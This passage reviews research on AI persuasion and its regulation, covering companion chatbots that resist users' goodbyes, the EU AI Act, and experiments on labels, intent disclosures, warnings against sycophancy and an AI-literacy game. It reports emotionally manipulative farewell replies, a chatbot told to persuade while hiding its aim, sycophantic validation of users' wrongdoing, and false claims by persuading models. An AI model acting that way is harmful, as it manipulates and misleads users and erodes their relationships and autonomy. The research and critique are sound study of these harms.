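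False claims don't seem to be the reason these models persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up its information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. The models probably make false claims because they run out of good facts when they have to produce many of them. Either way, training people to notice fear or scapegoating won't help them against calmly presented statistics, some of which are wrong.

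Hackenburg and colleagues measured only opinions. In the petition experiments described at the start, supplying information gave an AI system no particular advantage in getting signatures. Companies that run companion chatbots care mainly about behaviour, because many of them earn more when people keep talking.

### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer conversations with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these chatbots respond when a user tries to end a conversation. Users said goodbye in 11% to 23% of conversations across two chatbot services and an earlier experiment, and in more than half of the longest ones.

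The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers classified the replies to the goodbyes by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used some form of emotional manipulation, and the rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. None of the replies on the sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, were manipulative.

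About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which was the most common tactic. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others demanded an answer or hinted at something the user would miss, and 13% described holding the user back by force.

De Freitas and colleagues describe these replies as part of the apps' default behaviour because they appeared after only four exchanges. The companies may not have planned them, though. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will naturally object when someone leaves. They say they don't know whether the replies come from instructions, training or something else.

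The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot the researchers had built on GPT-4. Participants said goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could then stop or continue for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 Americans read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated, from 0 to 100, how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

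| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Seconds stayed | Inclined to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Force: "Grabs you by the arm" | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Neediness: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

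All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the neutral goodbye did. De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as up to a 14-fold increase in engagement. In absolute terms, people who read the hint sent between three and four more messages and stayed 82 seconds longer.

Some of this effect has little to do with emotion, because all five tactics invite an answer, while the control reply, "Goodbye and take care", ends the conversation. A fairer comparison would have included a harmless question, such as whether the user had enjoyed the chat. Many of the extra messages were also further attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in 75% of them people had repeated that they were going. In 43%, people were being polite.

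The researchers asked participants how guilty, angry, curious and entertained they had felt on reading the reply, then tested whether those feelings explained the longer conversations. Guilt and enjoyment explained no measurable part of the increase, while curiosity explained part of the hint's effect. Anger was associated with more messages but not more time, apparently because annoyed people wrote a quick retort, such as "Are you threatening me?"

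De Freitas and colleagues call the tactic that worked best "fear of missing out", but it is not a fear appeal in the usual sense, because it describes no danger and recommends no protection. It works more like a cliffhanger, which keeps people's attention by withholding information.

The result for guilt may not apply to people who use these apps every day. Participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes and had no reason to feel responsible for her. Someone who has confided in the same companion for a year might find "Please don't leave, I need you!" much harder to ignore. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. But the researchers didn't vary the conversation length for the needy message, and a ten-minute difference is weak evidence about the effect of a year's use.

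Competition between companies may do little to discourage the most effective tactic, which is for the chatbot to hint that it has more to say. People said they would be much more inclined to abandon an app whose chatbot was needy or forceful, but not one whose chatbot dropped such a hint. They rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so they recognised the tactic to some extent but didn't mind it enough to leave. However, they were judging an imaginary app after a single message, and might mind more if it happened every evening.

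### What European law prohibits

A chatbot may manipulate someone into staying for another 80 seconds without breaking EU law. Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if those techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It also prohibits systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely.

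De Freitas and colleagues say that the farewell tactics fit the Act's description of manipulative techniques. They may be right, but the Act also requires harm, and their experiments found only a short delay.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two ways manipulation can be wrong. It can harm people by interfering with their reasoning, even if they don't change their minds, which is what counting cues measures. It can also harm them through what they go on to believe or do, which is the Act's main concern. In the policy experiments, a large difference in the number of cues made no clear difference to what people believed or did, so these results don't support using the count as an early warning of worse outcomes before a developer releases a model.

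Experiments on outcomes can't settle the legal question either, because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in order to measure it. Akbulut and colleagues used small stakes instead, such as part of a £3 bonus.

A model can therefore produce many cues and still be legal, or produce none and break the law, for instance if its operator designed it to talk savers calmly into a ruinous investment using false figures. The hardest cases are probably those where the harm builds up slowly. A lonely fifteen-year-old whose companion chatbot sends messages begging him to stay every night may lose sleep and friends and fall behind at school over several months, although no single message does much damage. To judge whether that is significant harm, a regulator would need to know what happened to him over those months as well as what the chatbot wrote.

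## Warnings and labels on persuasive AI systems

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required the provider of any persuasive chatbot the Act allows to make sure users know they are talking to an AI system. In experiments, telling people only this did not measurably reduce how much a chatbot changed their minds, but also telling them what the chatbot was trying to do cut the change roughly in half. Warnings seem less effective against a chatbot that simply agrees with its user, and they can make people resist accurate corrections as well as propaganda.

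### Telling people that it is AI

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested AI-authorship labels on written messages. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a text by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views, so that the texts would have a good chance of persuading them. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the text, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

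The texts raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Support rose 0.11 points more among people who saw the AI label than among people who saw no label (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so even at the lower end of the interval, the label removed less than a fifth of the effect. Texts with the AI label raised support by 1.04 points less than texts with the human label. This difference could be chance, although older readers responded significantly worse to the AI label.

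Readers noticed the label, and 94.6% of those who saw it believed it. It was also new information to many of them. Without a label, only 31% of readers thought AI had written the text, and 39% thought a person had.

Some earlier studies found that labels made people view messages less favourably. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes one study in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed AI had written them, and another in which people disliked vaccine messages labelled as coming from AI. But those studies asked people what they thought of a message, which is a poor guide to whether it changes their minds.

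Labels may matter more for other kinds of writing, such as personal stories. Gallegos and colleagues asked GPT-4o for evidence and expert opinion, which readers can judge without caring who assembled it. But a mother's account of losing her child to measles would be much less persuasive if readers learned that no such mother existed.

### Telling people what the chatbot is for

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an AI label with a fuller disclosure in the week before Article 50 took effect. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and used the facts-and-evidence instruction that had persuaded people most in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. It was also told not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone.

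One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their conversation partner was a chatbot. The third saw the same card with an added disclosure of intent. The disclosure said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to hide that aim, named the position it would argue for, described its method and quoted the instructions. People had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, and a shorter version remained on screen during the chat. The chatbot had no information about which notice a person had seen, so it couldn't adapt to it.

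| Notice | Rise in support for the policy (out of 100) | Openly disagreed with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 | 7.5% |
| AI label and intent disclosure | 6.3 | 15.5% |

After adjustment for people's starting attitudes, the AI label changed persuasion by 0.06 points (90% confidence interval −1.97 to 2.08). The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything under 3.7 points as practically no effect. Adding the intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

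Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the AI label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 98% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the label on written messages gave many readers new information and made no difference either. In 2025 Esther Boissin and colleagues also found that conversations with a language model were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. Knowing that evidence came from a machine apparently gives people little reason to doubt it.

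The intent disclosure seems to have made people more critical without making them angry. On seven-point scales, counterarguing rose by 0.49, while anger rose by only 0.13 (−0.02 to 0.27) and stayed near the bottom of the scale. This fits the persuasion knowledge model better than reactance theory. The researchers asked about counterarguing after measuring attitudes, so people who hadn't changed their minds may have inferred that they had been arguing. The open disagreement in the chats is better evidence, because people typed it before they gave their final opinion.

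Some of the drop may simply be good reasoning. Suppose Priya is undecided about a policy and takes the chatbot for a balanced adviser, one that would speak for a good policy 80% of the time and for a bad one 20% of the time. Its support should then raise her confidence that the policy is good from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

If a user knows that an AI system would argue for a policy whether or not the policy is good, the system's support is not evidence that the policy is good, and she should consider only the facts it gives her.

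The average may understate the disclosure's effect on people who take it in. Only 79% of the third group remembered it afterwards. If it affected only those people, it reduced persuasion among them by about 8.6 points, or roughly two-thirds of the chatbot's effect. Wood and Quinn's figures imply about the same share for ordinary forewarnings. But people can take in a notice and later forget it, so the true reduction among those who took it in is probably between 6.8 and 8.6 points.

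The experiment doesn't show which part of the notice worked. The line about hiding the chatbot's aim may have mattered most, since it suggests that the campaign had something to hide. If so, a law that required operators to state only the aim might achieve less. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested just one model and one style of persuasion, on issues they chose because opinions on them were easy to change. Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, whereas a real voter could read the notice and close the window. Someone who sees the same notice every day may also stop paying attention to it.

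Campaigns have little incentive to write such a notice themselves, since people who read the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose binding disclosures that regulators can audit, modelled on the EU's rules for political advertising. Those rules, which don't apply to chatbots, require advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain how they chose whom to target.

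### A warning that needs no cooperation

A propagandist who ignores the law won't disclose anything, so it would help if a general warning from someone else also worked. Orchinik and Rand (2026) wrote a four-sentence warning of this kind for *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. It says that language models can sound convincing without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

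In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The measure of persuasion combined participants' opinions with their choice between two charities for a $100 donation. The warning reduced persuasion by 1.8 points (0.7 to 2.9). In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced persuasion by 3.2 points, which just missed statistical significance. A longer version that also named the side the model would take reduced it by 3.5 points.

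Orchinik and Rand, whose paper hasn't yet been peer reviewed, estimate from the combined results that the warnings reduced persuasion by 48% (37% to 60%). That may be too high. On average, people who saw no warning moved 8.4 points towards the model's side, and the warnings reduced that movement by 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The 48% is a weighted average of percentage reductions. The usual formula for the margin of error treats a percentage reduction as more precise when the unwarned group happened to move a lot or the warned group only a little, so results that favour the warning get extra weight. The estimate of a quarter comes from dividing one average by another, which is also crude, and the true reduction may lie between the two figures.

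With about 400 people in each group, naming the model's side could have added or removed about 3 points of protection, nearly as much as the general warning itself provided. The small gap between the general warning and the longer one therefore doesn't show that the added details are useless.

The warning's effect varied no more across topics and strategies than chance would produce, so there is no sign that it worked less well against emotional appeals. The warning also didn't measurably lower people's trust in AI in general (a change of −0.83 points out of 100, interval −2.35 to 0.69). That is reassuring, but the model was trying to persuade people in both experiments, so doubting it more always counted as a success.

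### When the chatbot is right

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had another language model check the 12,681 factual claims their chatbot made, and it rated 95.7% of them accurate. Their disclosure therefore reduced the influence of a chatbot whose statements were mostly true. The disclosure may still have been useful, because true facts that all support one side can mislead. But the same suspicion can also lead people to dismiss a correction.

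*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists disagree with, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants discussed the belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

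Before the conversation, a quarter of participants read nothing. Another quarter read that AI systems may be biased even though their designers try to keep them balanced. The third group read that ChatGPT had learned from material slanted against their own party (liberal for Republicans, conservative for Democrats). The fourth group read the same text along with facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans learned about his donations to Democrats and saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats learned about his donation to Donald Trump's inauguration and saw a photo of him with Trump.

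Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 among people who had read about the slant and by 0.86 among those who had also read about Altman, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. Without a warning, 34.4% of people gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22.1% of those given the strongest warning. The warning that mentioned bias without saying which direction it took had no measurable effect.

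These percentages probably understate the share of the correction that the warnings blocked. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who had agreed with a mistaken belief, and some of them would have agreed less when asked again even without talking to ChatGPT. If that drop accounts for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, ChatGPT moved people by 1.00 point, and the strongest warning removed about 34% of that. Orchinik and Rand's study has a similar problem, because their models nearly always argued against people's starting opinions.

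People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. DiGiuseppe and Robison take this as a sign that the warning activated party loyalty. But people who don't care about parties also have good reason to question a source they have just learned is slanted. If loyalty were the cause, the warning should have worked best on strong partisans and on people who dislike the other party. The researchers found no reliable difference for either group, or between beliefs that matched a person's party and beliefs that didn't.

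All the facts in the warnings were true but had nothing to do with whether ChatGPT was right about rent control. A politician could use the same method to protect supporters from an unwelcome correction, as the cult leader did with his recruit.

Researchers could test whether a warning weakens misleading persuasion more than accurate persuasion by randomly assigning people to an accurate or a misleading chatbot, with or without a warning. If the warning reduced misleading persuasion by d = 0.25, as the intent disclosure did, and had no effect on accurate persuasion, the experiment would need about 2,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the formula used earlier for threat and efficacy. It would need fewer if the researchers also measured attitudes beforehand.

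### Warnings about a chatbot that agrees

A chatbot can also influence people by telling them they are right. Suppose Dana left an old friend off her wedding guest list, the friend is hurt, and Dana asks a chatbot whether she did anything wrong. It answers that her decision was perfectly reasonable. This is sycophancy if it would have given that answer whatever she had done. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In their experiments, people who had talked to a sycophantic model about a conflict were less willing to repair it than people who had talked to a model that wasn't. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more likely to want to use it again.

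*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning helps. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat. The first said the chatbot was AI and not human. The second warned it might agree with and validate them "even when you are wrong". The third added that this harms people's relationships and wellbeing.

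The table shows each banner's effect (d) compared with no label. For the first four outcomes, the AI label's effects were all smaller than 0.08 in either direction.

| Outcome | AI label | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | no clear effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | no clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Seeing it as objective | no clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
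| Likelihood of using it again | no clear effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.01 |

The two sycophancy warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less, but none of the effects in the last two rows is distinguishable from zero. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings change what people think of the chatbot without reducing its influence, so they may give a false sense of protection.

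The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers had set d = 0.15 as the smallest effect worth having. For the two sycophancy warnings, three of the four confidence intervals in the last two rows include improvements larger than that. Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much the chatbot itself influenced people. If it had raised their belief that they were right by 0.3, a warning that halved this effect would lower the belief by 0.15, which is within the intervals for both warnings. The results rule out a halving only if the chatbot's original effect was larger than about 0.4.

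### Why agreement may be harder to resist

Even so, the warnings about persuasion had clear effects, while the warnings about sycophancy didn't. One explanation from Ibrahim and colleagues is that people assume a general warning is meant for others. The other experiments give this only mixed support, because Orchinik and Rand's general warning reduced persuasion but DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning about bias didn't.

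The first of those two texts also told people that someone may be using the model to manipulate them, while the second mentioned designers who try to keep it balanced. Learning that somebody wants to change your mind may be what matters. The sycophancy banners don't mention anyone with a motive, and say only that the chatbot "may" agree. They were also weaker warnings, since none changed any perception of the chatbot by more than 0.18, whereas the intent disclosure produced a 0.49 increase in people's awareness that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

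Another possible explanation is that people find it easier to discount a claim about the world than a compliment to themselves, which would fit Chan and Sengupta's findings on flattery. But Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju in which warnings also failed to reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused in political discussions. That result counts against this explanation, because politics is mostly about the world.

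The difference may instead be between argument and validation. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on opinions about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Most of the 616 participants talked aloud to GPT-4o for about ten minutes. When the researchers gave the model a position to maintain, participants' opinions moved towards that position, and they moved further when the position was that feminism hadn't gone far enough. The model's sycophancy affected how participants experienced the conversation but wasn't associated with how much their opinions changed.

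This is weak evidence that argument and validation work differently. Nearly all the conversations were sycophantic, which left few others to compare them with, and the researchers hadn't assigned sycophancy at random. Measuring opinion change can also miss some of sycophancy's effects, because a chatbot that agrees with someone may only make them more certain of what they already think.

Validation could also be hard to resist for a simpler reason. People who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can look for flaws in its arguments. If the chatbot takes Dana's side, she has to think of the arguments against her own view herself. A warning that it may agree "even when you are wrong" doesn't help her much if she thinks she is right.

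A warning also can't supply what the chatbot left out. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the preprint of the study by Cheng and colleagues, reports that sycophantic models were less likely than other models to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. Part of the harm may come from this omission rather than from the praise. If Dana ignores everything the chatbot told her, she still hasn't thought about why her friend is hurt. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend changing the models, for instance so that they present several perspectives or ask questions before taking a side.

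Researchers could separate these explanations by adding the same warning to a chatbot that argues for a view and to one that agrees with people who already hold it. They would also need a group that talks to a neutral chatbot, to measure how much influence the warning could remove.

### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried training people instead of warning them. They built LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which players take the role of a language model in training. Players predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers, and finally choose which of two answers would earn a higher reward. The game also explains why models make things up and how they use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

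The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then chatted with one of three chatbots, all based on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money without naming a particular cause, and one helped people book a hotel while promoting certain options as "featured". The researchers counted people as persuaded if they agreed to pay or chose a promoted hotel.

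The game reduced by 42% the odds that a chatbot persuaded someone (odds ratio 0.58, interval 0.35 to 0.96, p = 0.045). In the group that watched the video, 32.4% agreed to give money to the chatbot that had no cause. If the game worked equally well against all three chatbots, about 22% of players would agree, with an interval from 14% to just under 32%.

It is unclear why the game worked, if it did. Players rated their understanding of AI more highly than people who had watched the video did, but those ratings didn't predict who resisted the chatbots. Trust in AI didn't explain the result either, since it fell by similar amounts in both groups. The examples of persuasion in the game may simply have forewarned players, in which case the lessons about training would be unnecessary.

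The game also lowered the success rate of the charity's chatbot, so it may have made people more resistant to all requests. Fan and colleagues see some signs of better judgement in the amounts offered. Among people who agreed to pay, players offered more to the charity than video viewers did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43 against $61). But only about a dozen video viewers agreed to pay the chatbot without a cause, so a few generous people could have produced the second difference.

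Participants knew the payments weren't real. The researchers asked them to act as if they were, but people may be more generous, or more careless, with money they can't lose. Fan and colleagues also didn't compare the game with a short written warning. Orchinik and Rand's four-sentence warning takes seconds to read, and a school or company would want to know what the game's extra 15 minutes add.
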